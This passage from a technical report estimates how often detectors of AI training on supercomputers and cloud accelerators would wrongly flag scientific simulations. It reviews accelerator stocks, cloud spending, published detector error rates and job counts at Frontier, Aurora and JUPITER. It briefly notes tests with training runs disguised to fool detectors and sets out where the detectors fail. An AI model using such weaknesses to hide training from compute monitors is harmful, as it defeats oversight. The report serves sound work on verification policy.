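That 37% is almost certainly too high for NERSC as a whole. Only about 2% of users responded, and people who use machine learning are the most likely to answer a survey about it. If nobody else at the centre had machine learning in production, the 75 or so people who said they did would be 0.7% of all users. The survey also covers work that respondents do on other machines. The survey is better evidence of how the field is maturing, because the same bias probably affects every round. Reported expertise has risen gradually since 2018.

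A higher response rate is possible. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF 2024 User Survey Report* had answers from 860 of 1,637 users, or 52.5%, and about three-quarters of them used Frontier. Asking users in that survey what share of their node-hours went to training would be more useful than running another specialist survey. The answers would still need to be weighted by hours, because a few large projects use most of the machine's time.

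Publications give an indirect measure. A study from November 2025 found that about 16% of papers related to high-performance computing in 2024 used some AI method. "Some AI method" covers both training a large language model from scratch and sorting simulation results with a small classifier that might have run on a laptop. Papers also appear a year or more after the computing, so the 2024 figure partly reflects what machines ran in 2022 and 2023.

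The gap in the records extends beyond the Department of Energy. The US National Science Foundation pays for many of the computers that American universities use, but its allocation data do not identify AI training, according to a December 2024 report from a workshop it supported.

### Why the shares differ

AI's share of projects, papers, jobs and hours can differ widely even when every figure is correct. In this invented example, a machine runs 100 projects in a year. Figures in brackets count only AI, meaning papers that report an AI method, and jobs and node-hours used to train a model.

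| Kind of project | Projects | Papers | Jobs | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 70 | 140 (0) | 35,000 (0) | 7,000,000 (0) |
| Simulation, plus a small model fitted to the results | 22 | 44 (16) | 22,000 (10,000) | 2,420,000 (20,000) |
| Mainly training | 8 | 16 (16) | 3,000 (3,000) | 580,000 (580,000) |
| **AI share** | **30%** | **16%** | **22%** | **6%** |

AI's share is highest when measured by projects, because a project counts if it does any AI. The share is lower when measured by papers, because most papers from the mixed projects don't mention the model. The mixed projects have many training jobs but hardly any training hours, because their researchers test thousands of settings on a small network and each run uses only two node-hours.

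AI papers make up 16% of this machine's papers, the same share the publication study found. But a machine that does far more training could also have that share. If the eight training projects used ten times as many node-hours in the same number of jobs, training's share of the hours would rise from 6% to 38%, and the other three shares would not change.

The expected number of false flags would not change either, because both versions have 47,000 non-training jobs.

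## Cloud computing and the world's stock of accelerators

Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER together hold less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. A scheme that monitored large computers everywhere would mostly cover commercial data centres, so the number of researchers it wrongly flagged would depend heavily on how much simulation runs in them.

### Who owns the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 machines that opened between 2019 and early 2025. Each has chips suited to AI training and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The share of the dataset's total performance owned by companies rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset groups governments and universities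 as "public", so it gives no separate figure for either.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments tend to be much more open about their machines, so the true public share is probably below 15%. If the dataset included every public machine, that share would be only 1.5% to 3%.

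*GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the September 2025 update, keeps the 80% figure for companies and the same estimate of coverage. It was renamed because many of these clusters do work unrelated to AI. Who owns a machine doesn't determine how people use it, and public researchers can rent time on private machines.

The research institute Epoch AI is a better source for the size of the world's stock, since it counts chip sales instead of known machines. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia accelerator. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of them were probably running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one.

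### Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER on the same scale

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed / H100's peak 8-bit speed)

The H100's peak is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Frontier has about 9,600 nodes with four accelerators each, or 38,400 in all, and AMD rates each at 383 × 10^12 operations a second. Frontier's total is therefore about 14.7 × 10^18, which is equal to 7,400 H100s. (The 11.39 × 10^18 that Frontier reached on a mixed-precision benchmark is about three-quarters of this, so the rating looks reasonable.)

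| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share of the stock running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 38,400 | 7,400 | 0.05–0.06% |
| Aurora | 63,700 | at most 63,700 | at most 0.4–0.5% |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 23,500 | 0.15–0.2% |
| All three | 125,600 | at most 94,600 | at most 0.6–0.8% |

JUPITER's accelerators are similar to the H100, so each counts as one. The ceiling for Aurora also counts each of its Intel accelerators as one H100, which overstates their performance. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues rank El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, as the largest public machine. They put it at 22% of xAI's Colossus, which then had 200,000 accelerators. That makes El Capitan equal to about 44,000 H100s, and Aurora is probably smaller.

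This scale understates the capacity of scientific supercomputers. AI can use 8-bit numbers, but much simulation needs 64-bit ones, and Frontier's chips are far better at 64-bit work than their 8-bit rating suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the measure an imperfect proxy even for AI. The measure is accurate enough to show that the three machines are a tiny part of the stock, but not to compare how many simulations they run.

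The small share also means science machines could fall outside a monitoring scheme altogether. A regulator might cover every machine with at least 1% of the leader's performance, the cutoff Pilz, Sanders and colleagues used. With Colossus as the leader, the threshold was 2,000 H100-equivalents, and Frontier was well above it. xAI planned to expand its next site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would raise the threshold to 14,000, which would exclude Frontier but not JUPITER, while a fixed threshold would keep both.

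### Who uses the commercial stock

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock of accelerators at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI probably own much of the rest. Epoch AI includes national laboratories in an "other" category and doesn't give a separate figure for them.

Owners rent out many of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five largest AI developers used in December 2025:

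| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the running stock. Most of the rest is probably used for AI too. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model companies and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements among the likely uses, but doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

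But AI work includes inference as well as training. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes experiments as well as final training runs. Most of the jobs that a training detector should not flag in a commercial data centre are therefore likely to be inference rather than simulation.

Cloud providers' disclosures are mostly about capacity. Google, for example, says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business. That half includes running Google's own Gemini models for business customers, and Google doesn't say how much of the rest is simulation.

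A log of the jobs on a cluster, called a trace, could show how much accelerator time goes to simulation if it labelled each job by type of work. The trace would have to come from a general-purpose cloud, because one from a company that only builds language models would show almost no simulation and would not cover a drug company's rented accelerators. It would also have to record programs rather than rentals. A customer who rents eight accelerators for a month can run a thousand simulations on them, but the provider's billing system may show only one rental.

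### What market analysts report

Hyperion Research, a market research firm, estimates how much users of high-performance computing (HPC) spend in the cloud. Nossokoff (2025), in *A Random Walk in the Clouds*, puts this spending at $9.5 billion in 2024 and forecasts $12.4 billion for 2025 and $15.5 billion for 2026. The 2025 forecast seems to have been right, since Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *Market Update*, report growth of 29.7% for that year, which gives the same $12.4 billion.

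These figures include AI, and they cover what users pay for cloud services, not what providers spend on building them. They clearly leave out the biggest AI developers, since OpenAI alone reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Hyperion seems to be measuring spending by the laboratories, engineering firms and similar organisations that have long used supercomputers and now do AI too. The Next Platform noted that true spending would be somewhat higher than an older Hyperion forecast, because Hyperion counts only some users.

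Hyperion also asked sites how they divide their running time. AI took nearly half of their cloud time, and traditional simulation's share was 61% higher on their own machines than in the cloud. Nossokoff calls AI the primary workload. If that also holds on the sites' own machines, simulation takes less than half of the time there and so less than about 31% in the cloud. Other work, such as data analysis, would take the remaining fifth or more of cloud time.

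That survey had only 82 responses for one environment and 103 for the other. If it gave every site equal weight, a laboratory that rents two accelerators counted as much as one that rents two thousand. The categories are also loose, because a system Hyperion classes as AI may spend up to half its time on traditional HPC, and vice versa (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2025, *Market Update*).

Hyperion has a commercial reason to report a growing market, and probably to emphasise AI. It sells research and advice to help clients "seize growth opportunities", and its user forum, which includes vendors, aims to improve the industry's health. IBM, which sells software for scheduling HPC jobs, hosts one of Hyperion's papers. It's hard to say whether these interests make the simulation share too high or too low.

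The same paper, by Hyperion Research (2023), lists biosciences and computer-aided engineering as the two largest fields by cloud spending, and forecasts $2.3 billion for biosciences in 2025. If a detector monitored cloud jobs, many of the people facing an inquiry would probably work for drug companies and manufacturers rather than universities.

Other firms define the market differently. For 2025, *Cloud High Performance Computing Market* puts it at $14.5 billion and Mordor Intelligence's *Cloud High Performance Computing (HPC)* at $35.2 billion, nearly three times Hyperion's figure. Mordor also claims that AI training takes 40% of cloud HPC time, up from 15% in 2022. Both market estimates come from sales listings for paid reports, so they are better evidence of how much definitions vary than of the market's true size.

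### A low and a high estimate

Converting the spending figure in Hyperion's survey into accelerators can give the non-AI share of all commercial computing. The survey does not give this share directly, because the market it covers excludes the largest AI users.

OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.39 million H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, averaging a little over a million. Its bill of $16 billion works out at a price of about $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year, or $1.70 an hour. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025 and ended the year at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running, so the average for the year was about 8 to 10.7 million.

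| Assumption for 2025 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending by HPC users | $12.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Part of it that goes to non-AI work | 20% | 50% |
| Part of that work that runs on accelerators | 25% | 100% |
| Yearly price of one H100-equivalent | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| H100-equivalents doing non-AI work | 21,000 | 410,000 |
| Average running stock | 10.7 million | 8 million |
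| **Non-AI share** | **0.2%** | **5%** |

The second row has some support from the survey. The 50% figure includes all non-AI work as work the detector should pass. The 20% figure includes only simulation and is a guess, set somewhat below the survey's limit of 31%.

The third row is the weakest because its 25% is only a guess. Much scientific software still runs on ordinary processors, which a detector for accelerators would never pick up. Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues found in 2026 that 42.4% of sites use ordinary processors even for AI, so the true figure is very likely well below 100%. The low estimate also assumes that small customers pay twice as much as OpenAI.

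Both estimates are too high because they treat the whole bill as payment for computing, although it includes storage and other services. In a Hyperion survey, only 11 of 78 sites spent at least 80% of their cloud budget on computing. But the estimates also leave out simulations that companies run on their own accelerators and anything Hyperion doesn't count. With Mordor's market size instead of Hyperion's, the high estimate would be about 15%.

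It seems most plausible that 1% or 2% of the work on commercial accelerators as a whole is unrelated to AI. A verifier who monitored only the accelerators that traditional HPC users rent would find a higher share, about 6% to 50%, on the table's assumptions and if all of those users' AI work runs on accelerators.

### A small percentage of a very large number

Even the low estimate of 21,000 H100-equivalents is nearly three times Frontier's capacity on the same scale. If the average cloud simulation used 100 H100-hours, which is an invented figure, the low estimate would allow about 1.8 million simulations a year and the high estimate 36 million. A share of 0.2% can clearly include a great many jobs.

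The next table compares a scientific supercomputer with a much larger group of commercial clouds over one month. The job numbers are invented, and the detector catches 99% of training jobs and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs.

| | Science machine | Commercial clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 500 | 5,000,000 |
| Inference jobs | 0 | 4,800,000 |
| Simulation jobs | 9,500 | 200,000 |
| Simulation's share of jobs | 95% | 2% |
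| Correct flags | 495 | 4,950,000 |
| False flags on inference | 0 | 48,000 |
| False flags on simulation | 95 | 2,000 |
| **Precision** | **84%** | **99%** |

The detector's precision is much higher in the clouds, where only one flag in a hundred is wrong, because the five million training jobs there add correct flags. They don't reduce the number of false ones, and the detector wrongly flags 2,000 simulations in the clouds, 21 times as many as on the science machine. A scientist's risk of being wrongly flagged is the same in both places, because the detector flags 1% of simulations regardless of how many training jobs run alongside them.

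Many of those correct flags may also be useless, because a verifier already knows that large AI developers train models and would probably set aside any training they had declared. If 99% of the training jobs in the clouds are declared, only 49,500 correct flags remain alongside the same 50,000 false ones, and precision drops to about 50% even though the detector hasn't changed. If 99.9% are declared, precision drops to 9%.

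Growth makes the percentage even more misleading. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while cloud spending by HPC users rose by about 30%. If the numbers of jobs in the example grew at those rates for a year, simulation's share would fall from 2% to 0.9%, and precision would stay at 99%. A regulator that tracked only percentages could conclude that the problem was shrinking, even though wrongly flagged simulations would rise from 2,000 to 2,600 a month.

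## How often classifiers mistake non-AI work for training

The number of false flags depends mainly on the false-positive rate, and every count so far has used an invented rate. Several researchers have published measured or simulated rates for training detectors, but none tested a detector on the everyday jobs of a supercomputing centre. Each rate therefore needs some interpretation before it can be applied to a machine like Frontier.

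The table covers honest work only, meaning programs that nobody has altered to fool a detector.

| Detector | What it reads | Non-training work in the test | Errors on that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine counters inside the accelerator, once a second | inference and 16 to 19 non-AI programs | 3.06% of 30-second windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current into one accelerator, ten million times a second | inference, 24 single operations and an idle chip | probably 5% or less of non-AI traces (worked out below) |
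| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated power of a whole facility, 20 times a second | simulated inference | 1% of five-minute windows; 0.15% of day-long runs |
| Kimpson, comparison classifier | current into one accelerator, 200,000 times a second | inference, idle time and simple non-AI loops | no alarms in 57 minutes of non-AI work |

### Counters inside the accelerator

Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses readings that recent Nvidia accelerators provide at no cost, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, labels each 30-second window as training or not. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

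Most of the "others" are AI, so the 3.06% doesn't show how often scientific work is mistaken for training. The "others" come from 352 runs of inference and 185 runs of non-AI work. Only 65 of the 185 were scientific programs, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations (which compute the attraction among many objects). The rest were cryptocurrency mining, graphics and video work, idle chips and a few miscellaneous runs.

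The published rates imply roughly 375 false flags among about 12,300 non-training windows. If every run supplied the same number of windows, the false-flag rate for scientific programs could be anywhere from zero, if all the false flags fell on inference, to 25%, if they all fell on scientific programs.

Most of the mistakes were probably inference runs classified as training. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 deliberately difficult inference set-ups on an H100 and compared their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched from memory, with that of training. About a third of the set-ups fell inside the training range. An n-body program is less likely than inference to resemble training, because inference runs the same forward pass as training. The 3% rate is therefore more likely too high than too low for the scientific programs in this collection, but this is little evidence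 about other scientific programs.

The test was also fairly easy, because the classifier had usually learned from other runs of the same program. In a harder test, which left out each program in turn, the classifier learned from the rest and averaged 97.6% accuracy on the missing one. The collection has about 90 honest programs: 34 that train, 40 that run inference, and 16 or 19 that do neither (the paper gives both numbers). If each counts equally, two programs that the classifier always gets wrong would account for nearly all of the 2.4% error. A research group that relied on one of those two would have every job flagged.

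Longer windows barely improve accuracy, which is 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. The classifier seems more likely to be misclassifying particular programs consistently than making random errors, because a window 24 times as long ought to remove nearly all random errors. If so, a verifier can't remove the errors by waiting for several flagged windows on the same job.

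The headline figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include the runs in which the researchers disguised training as something else. This affects the detection rate more than the false-positive rate, because none of the non-training runs were disguised. But a classifier fitted to disguised training runs may be more likely to flag ordinary work, so a version fitted only to undisguised runs might raise fewer false flags.

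### Current flowing into one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were of AI training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into these three classes with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

Three-class accuracy reflects every kind of mistake, including labelling training as inference, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The unrounded accuracy is 96.6%, so about 32 recordings were misclassified. If all 32 were non-AI work labelled as training, the false-positive rate would be 13%.

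The paper's macro-averaged F1 score is 0.955, but it would be about 0.97 if all 32 errors were non-AI work labelled as training. F1 combines the precision and the detection rate for one class, and the macro average gives all three classes equal weight, so errors in the smallest class, inference, lower it most. For the score to be as low as 0.955, most of the errors must involve inference, so at most about a dozen of the 250 non-AI recordings (5%) were labelled as training. This limit is approximate because the published scores are averages over several fits.

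The number of non-AI recordings mistaken for training could easily be zero. If the classifier had labelled 32 inference recordings as training and made no other mistakes, its score would be almost exactly the published one.

Even a rate of zero on the 25 non-AI recordings would be weak evidence about how often a classifier would wrongly flag production simulations. Several of the recordings are of individual neural network operations, including convolution, layer normalisation and softmax. Each operation repeats in a loop for the whole recording, whereas a production simulation switches between many operations and stops to exchange data or save files.

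That difference matters because Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stands out mainly through the parameter update, a quieter phase that they expect to be limited by memory speed. A simulation might also have a quiet, memory-limited phase in every time step. A single operation run in a loop doesn't alternate between phases this way, so the test set largely leaves out the simulations that would be hardest to tell apart from training.

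### The same recipe on new recordings

Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's method on recordings made with the same models of chip and probe that they used. The undisguised workloads included prefill, the stage of inference in which a language model reads its prompt. A forest classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of undisguised workloads flagged 2.4% of the prefill windows as training. A second forest, fitted to the same recordings plus examples of disguised training, flagged all the prefill windows as training.

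That gap is surprising, because the inference in the original recordings was also prefill. But the models in Kimpson's recordings were much smaller, with 168 million parameters against 4 to 21 billion in the originals. The measurement chains also differed somewhat, and Kimpson's refitted classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. Prefill is AI work, so neither figure measures how often classifiers mistake scientific work for training. They do show that a good score on one set of honest recordings doesn't reliably predict the score on another.

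A classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same chip it later monitored did better, raising no alarms during 0.95 hours of non-AI work on the test day. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look like training. The examples used to fit it included dense matrix multiplication, operations limited by memory speed, and loops with a regular rhythm, all labelled as non-AI.

Less than an hour of monitoring is too short to rule out frequent alarms. The 95% upper limit is 3.2 alarms an hour, or about 77 over a day-long simulation. A verifier would also have to prepare the classifier on each centre's own chips, using labelled examples of that centre's work, which is a much bigger job than installing a finished detector.

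### Power at the building's meter

Kimpson and colleagues chose their 1% false-positive rate rather than measuring it. They ran the detector on simulated inference and set the threshold at the score that 1% of five-minute windows exceeded. The rate therefore holds only for that inference, against a background of small training and fine-tuning jobs. At this threshold, the detector caught at least 96% of honest training windows.

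For day-long runs they combined the windows by multiplying evidence. The evidence from one window is

1 / (2√p)

where p is roughly the share of 5,000 reference windows of inference that scored at least as high. The detector raises an alarm when the running product passes 1,000. Ordinary inference mostly gives values below 1, which push the product down. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the detector raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.44%.

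The method does not protect a simulation that really does have a training-like rhythm, even though this result looks excellent. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 reference windows multiplies the product by about 35, so two such windows would take it past 1,000 and set off the alarm after ten minutes. A simulation that only just reached the 1% level in every window would multiply the product by 5 each time and set off the alarm after 25 minutes.

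Kimpson and colleagues tested this weakness with a simulated non-AI program that loops at the pace of training. Three decision rules, each set to flag 1% of ordinary inference, flagged all 200 of its traces. This result was almost guaranteed, because they made the loop by smoothing the power changes in their model of training. The rules also wrongly flagged at least 97% of the traces of inference requests that arrived in regular bursts, and of a power controller that switched up and down every two and a half seconds.

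That controller has a counterpart in real hardware. On an A100, the group measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, which the card's power management produced whenever the load varied. A simulation with no suitable rhythm of its own could therefore show one produced by the chip. This should matter less on large machines, because the controllers of thousands of cards would not be synchronized.

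The false-positive rate for science therefore depends on how many simulations have large enough power swings that repeat between about 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, the band the detector searches. There is no survey of this. Molecular dynamics steps usually take milliseconds, which is far too fast, although regular pauses to save data can be slower. A time step in a very detailed climate or turbulence model can take about a second, which is within the band. If 2% of a centre's simulation jobs had a strong cycle in the band, the false-positive rate for simulation jobs would be at least about 2%, however rarely the detector mistook inference for training.

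### Records from working computing centres

The best-known public set of job records from a real centre does not fill this gap, because its classification task covers only neural networks. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released the records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a working cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 accelerators. Given a minute of readings from a job, a classifier has to identify which of 26 types of neural network produced them. The best basic method got 93% right.

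Every labelled job in the challenge's dataset trains a neural network. The dataset has no simulations for a classifier to flag by mistake, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. The researchers also created the jobs by running common networks, so the jobs aren't a sample of what the cluster's users do. Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as evidence that classifiers can tell machine learning from other computing, but the labelled jobs can't show this. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications later.

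One of their methods was right 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time on the first minute. They suggest that loading and preparing data may look much the same whatever network the job goes on to run. This matters for science because simulations also begin by reading files. A verifier would do well to ignore the first minute of every job, though that leaves nothing to classify in jobs that crash or finish almost at once.

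Rahman and Tajdari also cite a paper much closer to the subject here, *Classifying HPC and Machine Learning Workloads from System Telemetry*, which Weakley and colleagues presented to the Cray User Group, an association of sites with Cray supercomputers. They cite it only to support the claim that the two kinds of work can be told apart when nobody is hiding anything, which could be true whether the false-positive rate is 0.1% or 5%.

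Other research uses power records to recognise particular programs. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) identifies the programs running on an entire rack of nodes with one power sensor. Because this method recognises known programs, its success gives no error rate for deciding whether an unknown program is training. It could still help after a job is flagged. If a chemist says that the job was LAMMPS, a verifier could compare its power trace with those of earlier LAMMPS runs before opening an inquiry.

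*Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) combines Frontier's own power records with its job log to get the power of every accelerator in a job at 15-second intervals. Those readings are frequent enough to study energy use, but far too infrequent to run either detector on Frontier's past jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second window would contain two readings instead of 30, and Kimpson and colleagues found that their method needs at least two readings a second.

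The Frontier study also found that jobs in the same field of science use accelerator power in similar ways, so false flags would tend to cluster by field. A detector that misclassifies one group's plasma simulation as training may well misclassify another group's too, while flagging no chemistry jobs.

Cankur, Kulkarni and Austin (2025) studied another set of records, from the Perlmutter supercomputer at NERSC, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*. They found that 81% of jobs were memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limited them more than arithmetic speed. Of the jobs that requested accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55% never used more than half of it.

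Both findings are mildly encouraging, because training a large model usually involves long stretches limited by arithmetic speed, and developers tend to fill the memory. Rahman and Tajdari's full system first separates AI from other work, relying heavily on peak memory use and power, and many production jobs should look quite unlike AI by those measures. However, Perlmutter's jobs include AI as well as simulation, and the 19% that were not memory-bound could still be a great many jobs.

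### From test programs to science machines

These results suggest that the average simulation is easier to tell from training than inference is. The risk of false flags comes from a minority of programs that a detector may flag nearly every time. A test set of simple programs run on a single node is likely to miss these programs, partly because running at a larger scale can change how a program looks to a detector.

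Training on one accelerator produces only a faint rhythm in power draw. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the draw by just a few watts. The deep swings appear when many accelerators stop together to exchange results. Similarly, a fluid-flow simulation on one chip doesn't have to wait for data from other nodes, but when spread over 2,000 nodes, it may pause at every step while they swap data about the edges of their regions. A researcher could test the program on one chip, find no false flags, and still see it flagged at full size.

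Larger jobs are also more likely to be wrongly flagged if a classifier judges each accelerator separately and a single flag is enough. With a false-positive rate of 3% per accelerator and independent errors, it would flag 22% of harmless jobs on eight accelerators and 95% of those on a hundred. The rate would stay closer to 3% in a tightly synchronised simulation, where most accelerators look alike. Real jobs probably fall in between, since Cankur and colleagues also found that work was unevenly distributed across a job's accelerators. A verifier could require most of a job's accelerators to look like training, but nobody has measured how that rule performs on thousands of nodes. Rahman and Tajdari's tests used at most eight accelerators in one node.

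A classifier may also be less accurate on an unfamiliar chip, though how much less depends on the machine. Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight Nvidia chip models and tested it on a ninth, and accuracy was above 99% each time. When they fitted it to a single consumer chip and tested it on data-centre chips, accuracy often fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A verifier therefore needs examples from a range of hardware. The same programs ran on all nine models, so the result above 99% shows only that the classifier can recognise familiar programs on a new Nvidia chip.

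JUPITER is the easiest case, since its accelerators belong to the same Nvidia generation as the H100 and H200 in these tests. Frontier's AMD chips and Aurora's Intel chips have their own counters and power management, and none of the four detectors has an error rate for either make. The readings shouldn't be hard to get, as Jain and colleagues recorded the power of AMD accelerators every one or two milliseconds, but someone would have to fit and test the classifier from scratch.

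Simulations that run a trained model inside them (code C) may be the easiest to mistake for training. None of the four studies lists one among its non-training workloads, so any estimate of the false-positive rate for these simulations is a guess.

### How little sixteen programs can show

Even if Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had made no mistakes on its 16 non-AI programs, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate for such programs would be about 17%. If the classifier misreads a share q of non-AI programs, the chance that a random sample of 16 includes none of them is (1 − q)^16, which falls to 5% when q is about 17%.

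The same calculation gives the number of programs that a better guarantee would take.

| Distinct programs tested, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the share misread |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 99 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 185 non-AI runs are repeats of the same few programs, so they don't count as 185 independent tests. Treating them as independent, with no errors, would give an upper limit of 1.6% on the error rate, but running a Fourier transform for the tenth time reveals almost nothing about how the detector would treat a climate model. The same applies to Gargiulo and Kulp's 250 non-AI recordings, which contain ten repeats of each of 25 workloads.

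The 17% is also an upper limit, not an estimate. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would expect a rate of about 5.6% after 16 clean results. One mistake among the 16 would have raised the limit to 26%.

All of these figures assume that the 16 programs are a random sample of the work the detector will classify, with common programs more likely to be drawn than rare ones. But the researchers chose the programs, and they included cryptocurrency mining and video processing, which hardly ever run on Frontier. If only five of the 16 were scientific, a perfect record on those five would still leave an upper limit of 45% on the error rate for scientific programs, and even that assumes that five simple programs can represent scientific computing as a whole.

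No realistic set of test programs would be large enough to show that a classifier is accurate enough for strict uses. If one job in a thousand is training, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.011% for 90% of flagged jobs to be training. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 27,000 different non-training programs with no false flags. A verifier would instead have to count flags on a centre's own jobs and allow for the many near-identical runs among them.

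Showing that the rate is below a few per cent is much more practical, because some programs are far more common than others. Suppose 30 programs account for 80% of a centre's jobs. If the detector clears all 30, its false-positive rate cannot exceed 20%, even if it flags every other job. If it also clears 30 jobs drawn at random from the other 20%, the limit falls to about 1.9%. Clearing 60 jobs drawn at random from the whole machine would lower the limit only to 4.9%.

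The shortcut relies on each common program behaving the same way every time, but some don't, such as the particle physics program MILC. Someone would have to test each program at typical sizes and inputs, and repeat the tests as the software changes. Jain and colleagues, who needed similar profiles for managing power, concluded that profiling every workload on every system is becoming impractical.

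## Expected false flags at Frontier, Aurora, JUPITER and in the cloud

Suppose a verifier installs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier at a computing centre and it performs as published, flagging 98.9% of 30-second windows from training and 3.06% of those from everything else. Applying these rates to whole jobs assumes that a program looks like training either all the time or never, which is too simple but good enough to start with. Out of 1,000 jobs, the verifier should expect these results.

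| Share of jobs that are the target | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 24 | 89% |
| 5% | 49 | 29 | 63% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.1 | 31 | 0.3% |

The last row is closer to a search for undeclared frontier-scale training, and it assumes that none of the other jobs are training runs. If 5% of the jobs are lawful training runs, the classifier flags nearly all of those too. False flags then rise to 78 per 1,000 jobs, and only about one flag in 800 is correct.

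A yearly total also needs the number of jobs, which award lists and usage reports leave out.

### How many jobs the machines run

The best data on job numbers come from Frontier. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026), a study of computing time lost to node failures, uses records of 331,640 jobs that ran there in 2024. The records cover only INCITE and ALCC projects, and they exclude single-node jobs because most are interactive sessions or small debugging runs. The two programmes used 62.2 million node-hours that year, so the average job used a little under 190. If the rest of Frontier's 72.5 million delivered node-hours went to jobs of the same size, the total would be about 390,000 jobs. Including single-node jobs might double that total.

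The size of Aurora's job files is the best available clue to how many jobs it runs, and records from Polaris help to interpret it. *CQTwin* (Xu, Kurkure and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,513 jobs on Polaris in 2023. The Polaris job file for 2025 is 141 megabytes (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, 2026). If Polaris ran about as many jobs in both years, each row in that file averages about 950 characters, roughly twice the length that the data dictionary's examples suggested.

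If Aurora's rows are as long as Polaris's, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's 542-megabyte Aurora file for 27 January to 31 December 2025 would hold about 570,000 jobs. The 165-megabyte file for 1 January to 16 July 2026 would hold about 174,000, or roughly 320,000 a year. If Aurora's rows are longer, both counts are too high. A middle value of 300,000 jobs a year fits the award lists fairly well. Aurora's awards imply about 50 million node-hours a year, so the average job would take about 170 node-hours, close to Frontier's figure.

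Aurora could deliver more node-hours than its awards imply. *Real-time Optimization of Simulation and Data Processing Pipelines for Experiments* (2026) gives its size as 10,624 nodes, which would supply 93 million node-hours if they all ran all year. A job count can reveal little about the work inside the jobs. In a test described in the same paper, the team bundled large numbers of particle-detector simulations into multi-node jobs, with 102 processes running at once on each node. The test didn't use the accelerators, so a workload detector that monitors them would have recorded six idle accelerators per node.

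JUPITER's job count has to be assumed. If the machine delivers 44 million node-hours a year, about 85% of its maximum, and its jobs are about as large as Frontier's, it runs roughly 250,000 jobs a year. A centre with many small users could run far more. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (Jones, White and Innus, 2017) covers over 4.5 million jobs that an older American research supercomputer ran in three and a half years. That is about 1.3 million a year, the high value used for JUPITER.

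Cloud job counts are the least certain. The middle value assumes that an average of 9.1 million H100-equivalents run worldwide, the scale of 2025, and that each job uses 100 H100-hours. That gives 800 million AI and non-AI jobs a year. The low value is half that count, and the high value is double.

### Three cases for each setting

Each estimate of false flags in the next table is the number of jobs times the share that isn't AI times a false-positive rate. The low case uses the highest AI share because that gives the fewest false flags. An asterisk marks an assumption or a value borrowed from another setting.

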